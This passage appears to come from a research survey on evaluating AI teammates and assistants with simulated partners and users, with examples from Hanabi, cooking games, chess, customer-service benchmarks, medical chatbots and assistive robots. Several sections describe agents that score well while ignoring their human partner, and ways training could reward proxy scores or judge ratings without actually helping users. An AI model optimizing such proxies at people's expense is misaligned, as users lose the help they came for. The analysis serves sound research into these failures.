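*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar service for Hanabi, a card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and have a limited supply of hints for telling each other what to play. A perfect score is 25, and under the challenge's rules a team that makes three mistakes gets zero. The researchers trained simulated players on more than 147,000 games from an online Hanabi site, and anyone can register an agent to play 1,000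 games with these simulated players over the internet.

Dizdarević and colleagues made these players by cloning human play and then improving the clones through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from the clones' play. The two-player clones scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of their games before the extra training, and in 0.1 per cent or less after it. The improved players predicted the next move in unseen human games 63 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the original clones. They are reliable stand-ins for competent players, but they fail too rarely to represent someone who is struggling.

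The data also come from a community in which everyone follows some version of a shared set of conventions about what hints mean. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that these conventions are a large collection of techniques, which players mix according to their strength, so the games still vary. But the data leave out people who learned Hanabi at home and have never heard of the conventions. Failure is also poorly represented. Among the 1,858 two-player games that the researchers released, the average score is 23.4 and the lowest is 13. Online records may overstate success in general, because players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach (*The Hanabi Challenge*, 2019).

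The challenge's public leaderboard lists each agent's mean and median score, and a large difference between them suggests that some games went very badly. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played 100 two-player games with a written description of the conventions. Its mean was 9.9 and its median was zero, so at least half its games scored zero while others went well. The best agent used no human data and had a mean of 21.0 and a median of 22. An agent trained with a model cloned from the released games averaged 19.4. The leaderboard does not separate results by player type. Testing the simulated players alongside real people remains future work.

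### High scores without teamwork

An agent can also earn a good score while ignoring its partner. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measured teamwork in the cooking game by counting the times one player set something up for the other. For example, if one player puts an onion on a counter and the other cooks it, the handoff counts when the soup is finished, but passing the onion back and forth doesn't count.

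In the study, 36 students played with four types of agent in two kitchens. In the first kitchen, neither player could make soup alone, and teams that worked together more scored higher (a correlation of 0.81). In the second, either player could do the whole job, though passing onions across the central counter was quicker, and the correlation was only 0.19. The agents failed to take up 70 to 98 per cent of the objects that people set down in the second kitchen, compared with 37 to 41 per cent in the first. Some of these objects were probably not offers of help, since the measure counts every onion placed on a counter, whatever the person intended.

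Biswas and colleagues also wrote a program that simulates a capable person with a fixed method. It always puts onions on the counter for its teammate to cook. The table shows average scores in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. FCP is Strouse and colleagues' method of training with many saved partners, and the other three are later methods that create or choose partners differently.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With a model of human players | With students | With the onion-passing program |
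|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 100 | 76 | 36 |
| MEP | 100 | 140 | 50 | 43 |
| HSP | 120 | 160 | 41 | 0 |
| FCP | 60 | 100 | 23 | 0 |

The HSP agent did best of all with the model of human players but earned nothing with the onion-passing program. A developer who tested it only with the model would have missed this failure. This is the clearest case in these games of an agent doing well with typical simulated partners but failing completely with a competent partner that works differently. The result probably overstates how badly the agent would do with a person, because the program never changes its plan, while a person whose onions were piling up would eventually cook them herself.

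That ability to compensate makes every score in this research harder to interpret. Biswas and colleagues point out that a team's result may look fine because people made up for an idle agent. Someone who is new to the game, or who finds the controls difficult, is less able to do this, so one might expect the same agent to lower her team's score more. These results can't settle that, because the researchers do not report separate scores for the 23 of the 36 students who had never played the game before. They list the best teams for each agent but not the worst. With FCP, the best teams reached 60 points, compared with an average of 23.

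In a preliminary experiment, the researchers added a reward for useful handovers when training agents with three of the methods. Handovers became more common during training and scores stayed about the same, so these agents did not need to ignore their partners to score well.

### Beginners and experts

Several results suggest that AI collaborators can fail strong players as well as beginners. Wang and colleagues divided their simulated partners into a more skilled half and a less skilled half, and the agents fell further short of the best possible score with the skilled half. Training with more partners also helped less with that half. The researchers think the training populations contained too few experts who differed from one another. Because these results compare each team's score with the best it could have achieved, a team with an expert may still make more soup than a team with a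 beginner.

Chess offers finer control over skill. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used a form of the game in which a strong and a weak player share each side. A coin toss before every move decides which of them makes it, so the strong player has to leave positions that its partner can handle. The weak players were versions of Maia, a program that imitates people at a chosen level. The 1100 version imitates players who rank above only about a fifth of the users of an online chess site, and the 1900 version imitates strong club-level players there. The opposing side paired a weak player with Leela, a superhuman chess engine that makes no allowance for its partner.

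The most successful engine considered who might make each of the next two moves, predicted what they would do, and chose the move with the best average prospects. With the 1100 player as its partner, it scored 66.5 per cent of the points, counting a draw as half a win. It scored only 14 per cent in ordinary chess against Leela, so playing well with a weaker partner is evidently a separate skill from playing well alone.

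The engine needs a model of its partner, and the researchers tested what happened when that model was wrong. A score above 50 per cent means the engine's team beat Leela's team.

| Partner | Engine with the right model | Engine with another model |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 66.5% | 55% (model of Maia 1900) |
| Maia 1900 | 65.5% | 53% (model of Maia 1100) |
| A different program, as strong as Maia 1100 | 55% | 44% (model of Maia 1100) |
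| A model of one person, rated 1650 | 68% | 57% (model of Maia 1900) |
| A model of one person, rated 1950 | 66.5% | 53% (model of Maia 1900) |

When its model of the partner was wrong about skill, the engine lost most of its advantage but still beat Leela's team. When the model was wrong about style, the engine did worse than Leela did with the same partner, although Leela had no partner model. That partner, the program in the third row, was as strong as the expected one but chose very different moves.

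The last two rows concern models trained on particular people's games. Hamade and colleagues extended this test to 23 individuals rated between 1400 and 1900, and gave the engine the general Maia model closest to each person's rating. The median score was 53.3 per cent. The engine was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23, and the other five results were too close to call. A model of the typical player at someone's level therefore helped with most of these individuals, but less than half as much as a personal model could.

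Training an engine with too weak a partner did more harm than training it with too strong a partner. Engines built for the stronger partner always stayed ahead of Leela's team when they played with the weaker one, but engines built for the weaker partner did not always do so with the stronger one. In a second version of the game, the engine names a type of piece and its partner decides how to move it. There, an engine trained with the 1100 player scored 37.5 per cent when paired with the 1900 player, while one trained with the 1900 player scored 54 per cent with either. Hamade and colleagues suspect that engines built for beginners take risks that work only if the other players make beginners' mistakes.

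However, the chess scores only partly measure how well the engine helped its partner, because much of its success came from setting traps for the weak player on the opposing side. A version that only set traps scored 62.5 per cent, and one that only helped its partner scored 57 per cent. The experiments also included no human players.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports an earlier Hanabi experiment with human players. Two agents and a group of experts, who each had more than 500 hours of practice, were paired with a range of unfamiliar players under random usernames. Both agents did better than the experts overall. The agents tended to do better than the experts when paired with non-experts, but the experts did clearly better when paired with other experts. Each group played few games and the margins of error were large, so the results only hint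 that an agent can beat experts on average while remaining a worse partner for an expert.

Scores also don't measure how people feel about a partner. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, asked 29 people to play three games with a hand-written program and three with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, without telling them which was which. The training method, Other-Play, discourages private codes by preventing the agent from relying on arbitrary choices, such as which colour means what. In earlier tests, the agent had scored 24.1 points with a copy of itself, 22.5 with separately trained agents and 15.8 with a small group of people.

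MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* describes a study in which people played the cooperative card game Hanabi with a trained agent and with a hand-written program. The researchers expected the trained agent to score higher and be more popular. The scores did not differ significantly, and people clearly preferred the hand-written program. Participants found the trained agent unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team did well. Most rated themselves as fairly experienced at Hanabi, so the result may not hold for beginners.

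Later studies have involved more people. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) includes an experiment in which 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a trained agent, to help develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people played with a variety of agents. Measures such as how varied an agent's actions were and how well it worked with other agents predicted which agents people liked better than the team's final score did. Training an agent only to maximize the score does not reward it for being a partner that people would choose to play with again.

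## Evidence from conversational assistants

Chatbots have no built-in score, so researchers judge them by asking people which of two replies they prefer, or by checking whether a task ended correctly. Most studies of simulated users only compare them with real ones. Suh and colleagues also trained assistants with different user simulators, kept everything else the same, and then had real people use them.

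### One assistant, several simulated users

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of a small, three-billion-parameter language model with the same scoring and training algorithm. They then recruited 283 people for writing tasks, such as a blog post about taking up a new language. Each person wrote with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns, picking the better reply at every turn and continuing from it.

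One copy of the assistant had trained with a language model instructed to play a user. It won 50.6 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people showed no sign of preferring it. Another copy had trained with a simulator fine-tuned on messages from real users. It won 58.1 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95 per cent confidence interval 54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 per cent with the copy trained with the role-playing model.

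The researchers tested more versions on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant has to write the next reply. Language models grade each reply against a checklist written for that conversation.

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing model with a plain instruction | 53.6% | 55.4% |
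| Role-playing model that starts from a real user's first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing model with a random personality note | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The personality notes therefore closed about half the gap between the plain role-playing model and the fine-tuned one. Using larger role-playing models did not close the rest. Assistants trained with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters playing the user satisfied 57.5 and 59.2 per cent of the items, which is not a significant improvement. Fine-tuned simulators did improve with size, and the assistant trained with the largest one satisfied 64.8 per cent. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model copies real messages more accurately.

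The advantage was greatest in creative writing, role play and editing. In mathematics and coding, assistants trained with the plain role-playing model did not differ significantly from those trained with the fine-tuned model, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on working out what the user wants.

A developer who tested the assistants only with the plain role-playing model would have seen almost none of this. The next table gives each assistant's mean score out of 100 with different simulated users. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please than others.

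| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with plain role-playing | Trained with personality notes | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with personality notes | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator, new to all | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

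When tested with the simulator it had trained with, the assistant in the third column scored 20 points higher than before training and came within 0.2 points of the best score. It fell 9.8 points behind the best when tested with the second fine-tuned simulator, which learned from later conversations with other chatbots. In a related test, the researchers compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and one trained with the role-playing model that starts from a real message. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the gap between the two assistants widened as the conversation went on.

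This is good evidence that the choice of simulated user affects how well an assistant works with people in general, but it doesn't show how rare users fare, because the human study measured average preference and did not report results for different kinds of people. The training could have made the assistant worse for some group and still produced a win rate of 58.1 per cent. For example, the average would be the same if 5 per cent of participants preferred the trained assistant only a fifth of the time and the rest preferred it just over 60 per cent of the time. Participants' comments suggest that preferences varied. Some who wanted something brief found the winning assistant's replies too long or too literary.

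Fine-tuning also does not give rare users extra weight. The simulator learned from a public log of conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, so people who are rare in that log should also be rare in the simulation. The experiment compares a population that left out much of what people normally do with one that included more of it, so it does not show what happens when a type of user is present but rare.

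Later training studies have relied on automatic tests. Phan and colleagues trained their simulator on human conversations and on awkward behaviours such as shifting requirements, then used it to train an agent for eight kinds of task. The agent did better than one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulators. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also scored its assistants on WildBench, and found that rewards directly from the user simulator worked better than rewards from a separate judge. This makes the simulator's errors matter more, because one that misrepresents some users would supply both the wrong messages and the wrong rewards.

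### Different results for different speakers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) reported results by group in *Lost in Simulation*. They used the online shop tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test in which an assistant handles customer service by looking up and changing records in a database. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one. The assistant succeeds if the database ends up with exactly the correct records and the customer hears all the information she asked for.

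Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four tasks from a pool of 18. The assistant was always GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The American participants were either white people who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American or Black people who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English. The researchers recruited about 40 people for each combination of age group and dialect, but could find only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over.

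| American participants | Success, Standard American English | Success, African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |

The overall difference between dialects remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria, who were all under 35, succeeded in 43.5 to 46.2 per cent of tasks. The differences between countries were not significant.

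Seshadri and colleagues also measured how well simulated users predicted these results. They had GPT-4o play the customer five times on each shop task, which gave every task a simulated success rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent, and chose three tasks at each level. The calibration error is then

Σ w(i) × |human(i) − simulated(i)|,

where human(i) and simulated(i) are the success rates at level i and w(i) is the share of the human attempts made at that level. At the level where simulated users always failed, for example, American participants succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time, an error of 30.8 points. At the 60 per cent level they succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time, an error of 21 points. Averaged over all six levels, the error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

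Unlike this measure, a plain average lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each level, the simulated average is 50 per cent. As a forecast, that is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, despite the errors at individual levels, but about 11 points too optimistic for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

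Some of the calibration error is probably luck. A task that simulated users complete one time in five has a 33 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, and it would then count as a task they never complete. But such luck affects every group, so it does not explain why the error is so much larger for one dialect.

The clearest difference between the two groups of Americans was in the mistakes the assistant made. It took the right kind of action but got the details wrong in 39.0 per cent of tasks with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2 per cent with speakers of Standard American English. The two groups wrote messages of about the same length and were polite in nearly the same share of their turns, at 19.1 and 19.7 per cent. Simulated customers were polite about twice as often, in 39.2 per cent of turns. The study did not establish what led to the mistakes,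 and simple counts of polite words evidently do not capture it.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2 per cent of the failures with people to the user and 24.5 per cent to the assistant. With simulated users, the figures were 40.0 and 48.9 per cent. An assistant trained with these simulated users would therefore get plenty of practice at carrying out clear requests but less at noticing that a user had misunderstood or left something out.

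But Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as it was, without training it on these simulated users. Their study shows that the simulation represents some people worse than others and that the assistant served some people worse than others, but not that the first caused the second. To find out, researchers would need to train assistants with different simulators, as Suh and colleagues did, and compare the results for each group.

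Changing the simulator's instructions reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling the simulator to limit its politeness reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6. Assigning a simulated user to a group can therefore make it less like the real people in that group, which is a reason for caution about simulated disabled users as well.

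### Too polite, too forthcoming

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a broader comparison on the same benchmark. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer in 165 shop and airline tasks, then had 31 language models do the same. The assistant was a newer model, GPT-5.2.

Real customers used three words or fewer in 29.0 per cent of their messages, compared with 1.0 per cent when GPT-4o played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages, compared with 15.3 per cent for real customers. It also expressed uncertainty twice as often as they did, even when its instructions were clear.

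In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for identification, a real participant typed only a name and a postcode, and later could not say which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same facts in full sentences, volunteered that it did not remember the order number, and confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. The simulated customer finished in three turns, while the real one took eight.

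For each habit, the researchers compared the simulated rate M with the human rate H using the formula

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100,

which gives 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o's score for short messages is about 7. They averaged such scores within four areas (style, how the user gives information, how she clarifies things and how she reacts to errors), then combined these with two other measures: how well the simulated users predicted task success, and how closely their ratings of the assistant matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall. When the researchers compared one group of people with another in the same way, the score was 92.7.

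Customers who explain themselves fully and stay patient make an assistant's job easier. The assistant succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, at up to 77.8 per cent. Phan and colleagues report rates of 82.4 to 84.4 per cent with three leading commercial models as the customer. They compare these with a rate of 63.6 per cent with people, which appears to come from the same human data. If it does, their gap may be larger partly because their assistant, which ran on GPT-5.5, was better.

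Simulated users can also be harder to help than real people. The assistant had a lower success rate with all four of the specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested than it did with people. The researchers attributed this to the simulators' poor instruction-following, and one simulator sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A simulated user can therefore be difficult in ways that people are not.

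The tendency to be helpful probably comes from the models' own training. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes how models playing a user slip back into the assistant's role and write long, polite messages full of explanation. It is hard to correct one habit without affecting others. Drawing on their own findings, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its rate of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human rate of 11 per cent. But its rate of uncertain messages rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human rate of 6 per cent, and its overall score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

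They also asked participants whether the assistant had done what they wanted. Participants judged it successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check had marked as failures, and judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those marked as successes. The check requires an exact match with the expected records, so it can fail an assistant for a reasonable alternative. Seshadri and colleagues used the same kind of check, so the difference they found between dialects is in completed records. The difference in how well people felt the assistant had served them could be larger or smaller.

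Language models are no more reliable as judges of the user's experience. GPT-5.1 read the conversations and rated the assistant much more favourably than the participants did, most of all on how human it seemed. Training on such ratings could reward an assistant for conversations that frustrated the user.

### Many simulators, similar users

Zhou and colleagues score behaviour by comparing averages, so a simulator whose users all behave the same way could in principle score well. If every simulated customer wrote three words or fewer in 29 per cent of messages, the simulator would get a perfect score for short messages, even though some real people may write nearly all their messages that way and others almost none.

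Mehri and colleagues avoid this by sorting whole conversations into clusters of similar behaviour. On their measure of missed behaviour, where zero means nothing is missed, two samples of real users differed by only 0.025 for coding and 0.016 for writing. The best of the 24 simulators scored 0.260 for coding. For writing, the best was UserLM-8b, at 0.392, but it was trained on the log the real conversations came from. The best general-purpose models scored 0.482 for writing. For every simulator, a simple classifier could tell descriptions of simulated users' behaviour from those of real users' behaviour at least 90 per cent of the time.

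Gemini 3.1 Pro, the simulator that came closest to real users in coding, reproduced people who reject a suggestion or ask for an alternative. It largely missed those who write tersely, treat the exchange as a transaction and give orders, and it produced too many who greet the assistant, thank it warmly and say goodbye. A skilled programmer in a hurry may well be terse and give orders, and an assistant trained with Gemini would seldom have encountered such a user. Terse customers and programmers are not rare, so the simulators miss even some common kinds of user.

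Many simulators behave alike, which weakens the precaution of using several. Mehri and colleagues compared all 24 simulators with one another on a scale where zero means identical behaviour. Nearly a third of the comparisons were below 0.10, whereas the simulators' distances from real users on the same scale ranged from 0.246 to 0.660. An assistant that does well with nine unfamiliar simulators may therefore have passed a similar test several times. The result is more reassuring if some of the simulators behave differently from the rest, as UserLM-8b does.

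Adding a simulator to a training mixture likewise helps only if it behaves in ways that real people do and the other simulators don't. Drawing each coding conversation at random from either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 slightly reduced the distance from real users, from 0.246 for the better of the two to 0.226 for the mixture. Combining Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves much like it, increased the distance from 0.297 for Gemma alone to 0.346.

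A simulated population can have the right overall mix of behaviour and still misrepresent the individuals in it. For example, beginners might tend to ask vague questions and want explanations, while experts ask curt questions and want only the answer. A simulator could get the proportions of beginners, experts, vague questions and curt questions right but have beginners ask the curt questions. An assistant trained with it would learn to give the shortest answers to the people who most need an explanation.

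Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing measures could detect faults in a simulator. They took records of real people working with an AI agent on projects such as web apps and games, and had a model replay each person's part with a new agent. They then deliberately spoiled the replays in ten ways, such as making the simulated user pursue a different goal, forget the real user's requirements or approve broken work.

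Of the four earlier sets of measures tested, two detected six of the ten faults, one detected five, and the set adapted from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. Some combined scores were higher for the users who accepted broken work than for the normal ones. None of the four sets detected when the simulated user favoured a particular agent, though this changed how the agents ranked.

The researchers' own set of measures caught all ten faults, but the researchers had designed both the faults and the measures. The set tests separately whether simulated users rank agents correctly, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each one keeps the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represents. Of six simulators, the one that ranked agents most accurately did not represent people best. A developer could therefore choose a simulator that identifies the best agent on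 average and still train with simulated users that do not preserve a particular person's needs.

### Members of the public with a medical question

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* is an Oxford study of how people with little expertise use chatbots to make medical decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults to match the national population. Each participant read one or two scenarios written as though they were the patient, and decided what care to seek, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used one chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

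The researchers also gave the cases directly to the three chatbots. Then they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told GPT-4o that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbots alone, given the whole case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
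| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those without one, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. Tests with simulated patients gave some indication that using a chatbot is harder than reading a complete case, but they greatly understated how much harder.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human conversations to see what went wrong. Sixteen began with a message that gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could say. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in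 a dark room.

Correct suggestions from the chatbots often failed to help people. The chatbots mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, roughly twice as often as people named one afterwards. They suggested about two conditions per conversation, a third of which were correct, and the conditions people eventually listed were only slightly more accurate. If training rewarded an assistant for mentioning the right condition, it could receive the full reward without helping the person. To be useful, the assistant would have to help people tell the right suggestion from the wrong ones, and training with a simulated patient that can do this unaided gives it little incentive to learn how.

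The simulated patients were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, the simulated patient chose the right level of care in all ten runs or in none. People given the same case and chatbot varied much more. The simulation also poorly predicted which cases people would find hard. On cases where simulated patients using GPT-4o scored ten points higher on the level of care, real people scored only about three points higher. Simulated and real scores for naming a relevant condition showed no relationship.

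These participants were ordinary adults who were novices in medicine, and the simulation failed to represent most of them. Low health literacy is also common. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a 2006 survey in which 36 per cent of adults had basic health literacy or less.

The study is limited as evidence about training, because no one had trained the chatbots with simulated patients. The participants were also only imagining their symptoms. The conversations date from 2024, and current models have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions. But even then, the chatbots alone could identify a relevant condition in nearly every case, so medical knowledge was not the main obstacle.

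### Simulated beginners who learn too easily

Simulating a beginner is difficult partly because a language model has to suppress knowledge that a beginner lacks. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train models to be capable and to correct themselves, whereas a realistic student keeps making mistakes that follow from what she hasn't yet understood. *StudentSim* (2026) describes research in which teachers found simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language, and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

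*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested whether seven language models could maintain a misconception. At any hint of correction, they tended to abandon it and work out the right answer from their own knowledge, even when the correction didn't address the mistake.

An assistant might practise tutoring with such simulated students, including one who believes that you add fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms. If the tutor asks "Are you sure?", this student corrects the mistake at once. Carefully explaining why the method fails would earn the same marks but take longer, so training that rewards short lessons would favour the question. But a real beginner might well answer yes.

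## Evidence from disabled people and assistive robots

Researchers can compare a simulated beginner with many real beginners. But some disabled people do things in a way that hardly anyone else does, so researchers may be able to compare a simulation of such a person only with that person. An often-repeated example involves automated cars.

### A wheelchair moving backwards

In *We Count*, a talk given during the Covid-19 pandemic, Jutta Treviranus, director of the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, recalls testing several machine-learning models for guiding automated vehicles through intersections. She tested them with a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, effectively but erratically. Every model would have driven on and run the friend over. The developers told Treviranus to come back after they had trained the models on more data about people in wheelchairs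 at intersections. When she did, the models gave the same result with greater confidence, because they had learned from the data that people in wheelchairs move forward.

This is her own account of an unpublished test. She does not name the models or say how confident they were, and the details vary: in the talk she dates the test to 2015, but in a podcast interview, This is HCD's *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026), she dates it to 2013 and adds that a transport ministry had asked for it. *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!* (Treviranus, 2017) describes a friend called Adam who also travels backwards, pushing himself with his feet faster than most pedestrians walk. Strangers sometimes grab his wheelchair, turn it round and push him back to the pavement. He may be the same friend, although her later accounts describe a woman. The story illustrates how extra data might make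 a system worse for someone, but it can't show how often this happens.

The test also concerns prediction rather than collaboration, because the car and the pedestrian share no task. Treviranus doesn't mention simulated partners either. But an assistant often has to make the same kind of prediction. For example, a robot that brings a spoon to someone's mouth has to anticipate where that person's head will be.

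A simple calculation shows how more data could have this effect. Suppose a model groups all wheelchair users together and estimates how often they travel in the direction they face. A standard method adds two imaginary cases to the counts, one who moved forward and one who didn't, so that the model is never completely certain. After ten wheelchair users who all moved forward, the estimate is 11/12, or 92 per cent. After a thousand, it is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9 per cent, which is more accurate for the group but more misleading about the friend.

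Treviranus says in the interview that some developers even oversampled the new data, giving wheelchair users more than their natural share. That wouldn't help in this example, because if one wheelchair user in a thousand travels backwards, counting every wheelchair user ten times doesn't change that proportion. But a model that tracked the friend for a second or two could detect her direction of travel whichever way she faced. The fault may therefore have been partly in the information the models used.

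### People far from the average

Since 1979, Treviranus has asked people she meets what they need to thrive, and she plots the answers as points in a many-dimensional space. About 80 per cent of the needs fall close together in the middle fifth of the space, and the other 20 per cent are scattered across the rest. Disabled people tend to be in the outer region, and in her view their data share only their distance from the average. She argues that even full proportional representation in the data would not solve the problem, because a statistical system would still follow the average or look for some large cluster.

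She describes the collection as informal, so the percentages are rough. But geometry supports part of her argument. If two people are equally far from the average in unrelated ways, they are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the average, so the average would be a better guide to either person than data about the other.

This applies less when people's differences are related. Most people who use a screen reader need buttons with text labels, so data about some of them should help the others. More data about a category should help with needs its members share, but perhaps not with an unusual way of crossing the road.

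In *We Count*, Treviranus also explains why such data may be missing. Some people leave few digital traces because they have little access to digital services. Developers may mistake unusual records for noise and delete them to improve performance. People with highly unusual needs are easy to recognise in a data set even after their names are removed, so they give up more privacy than others to appear in it. In the interview, Treviranus adds that many people avoid identifying themselves as disabled where they expect discrimination.

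Her centre has tried a remedy she calls the "lawnmower of justice". It cuts the top off the bell curve so that typical people count for less in training and others count for more. She says that systems that give more weight to people at the edges of the curve respond better to the unexpected, but she gives no figures. Like any reweighting, the method cannot help someone who isn't in the data.

### How a simulator represents an impairment

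The safety that simulation offers matters most for robots that touch people. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) is a physics simulator in which robots practise six kinds of care: scratching an itch, bathing, feeding, giving a drink, dressing, and lifting a person's arm back onto a bed. The simulated person has 40 movable joints and the body of a typical man or woman. The simulator gives each new person one of three impairments at random.

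| Impairment | What the simulator does | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tremor | Shifts the angles of the head or arm joints back and forth | Up to 20 degrees each way |
| Weakness | Multiplies the maximum strength of every joint | 0.25 to 1 |
| Limited movement | Multiplies the limits of every joint's range | 0.5 to 1 |

For a tremor, the joint angle at step t is

q(t) = q + ε × (−1)^(t mod 2),

where q is the angle the person is aiming for and ε is the size of the tremor. With ten steps a second, the arm shakes back and forth five times a second, and by the same amount each time. All values within a range are equally likely, so the average person with weakness has 62.5 per cent of full strength and nobody has less than 25 per cent. Nobody has both a tremor and weakness, gets tired, or is weak on only one side.

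These settings change what the person's body can do but not how she has learned to manage. Someone who has had a tremor for years may brace her elbow against a table or ask for a half-full cup. The braced elbow may get in the way of a robot that has practised only with people who shake. Erickson and colleagues also include human preferences, such as a dislike of spilled food or of fast movements near the body. But they give every simulated person the same preferences and weights, so none of them would accept a few spills in exchange for a quicker meal.

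The researchers first trained four commercial robots with people who held still. They then trained each robot together with a simulated person who learned to help, for instance by rotating an arm so that the robot could reach an itch underneath. The table gives success rates for the best robot in each task.

| Task | Person holds still | Person helps |
|---|---|---|
| Itch scratching | 54% | 68% |
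| Bed bathing | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |

The average rises from 53 to 83 per cent. However, the researchers tested each robot with the simulated person it had learned alongside, so some of the gain may come from habits the two developed together, as happens in self-play. The figures also combine all three impairments, so poor results with one of them may not show.

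Real people exposed faults in these robots that the simulated people had not. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) let people sit in a virtual version of the scene, where a robot could not hurt them. Their study with eight participants revealed "significant, unexpected shortcomings" in the control programs supplied with the original simulator.

### Searching for movements that break a robot

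Testing with a few people finds only the problems that those people happen to cause. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) developed an automatic search for other problems. They used the itch-scratching task, with a robot arm mounted on the person's seat. The itch is in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm, and only the person knows which. The robot succeeds if it keeps up useful contact for 25 of the 100 time steps, and it loses points for touching the person elsewhere.

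The researchers trained a simulated person and a robot together. They then kept the person's behaviour fixed and trained a new robot to help her. The new robot succeeded nearly every time, but it had only worked with this one simulated person.

To find out what would break the robot, they trained other simulated people to lower its score. A person who flails wildly can defeat almost any robot, so the search also penalises movements that look unnatural. Each new person learns to maximise

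−R − λ × D,

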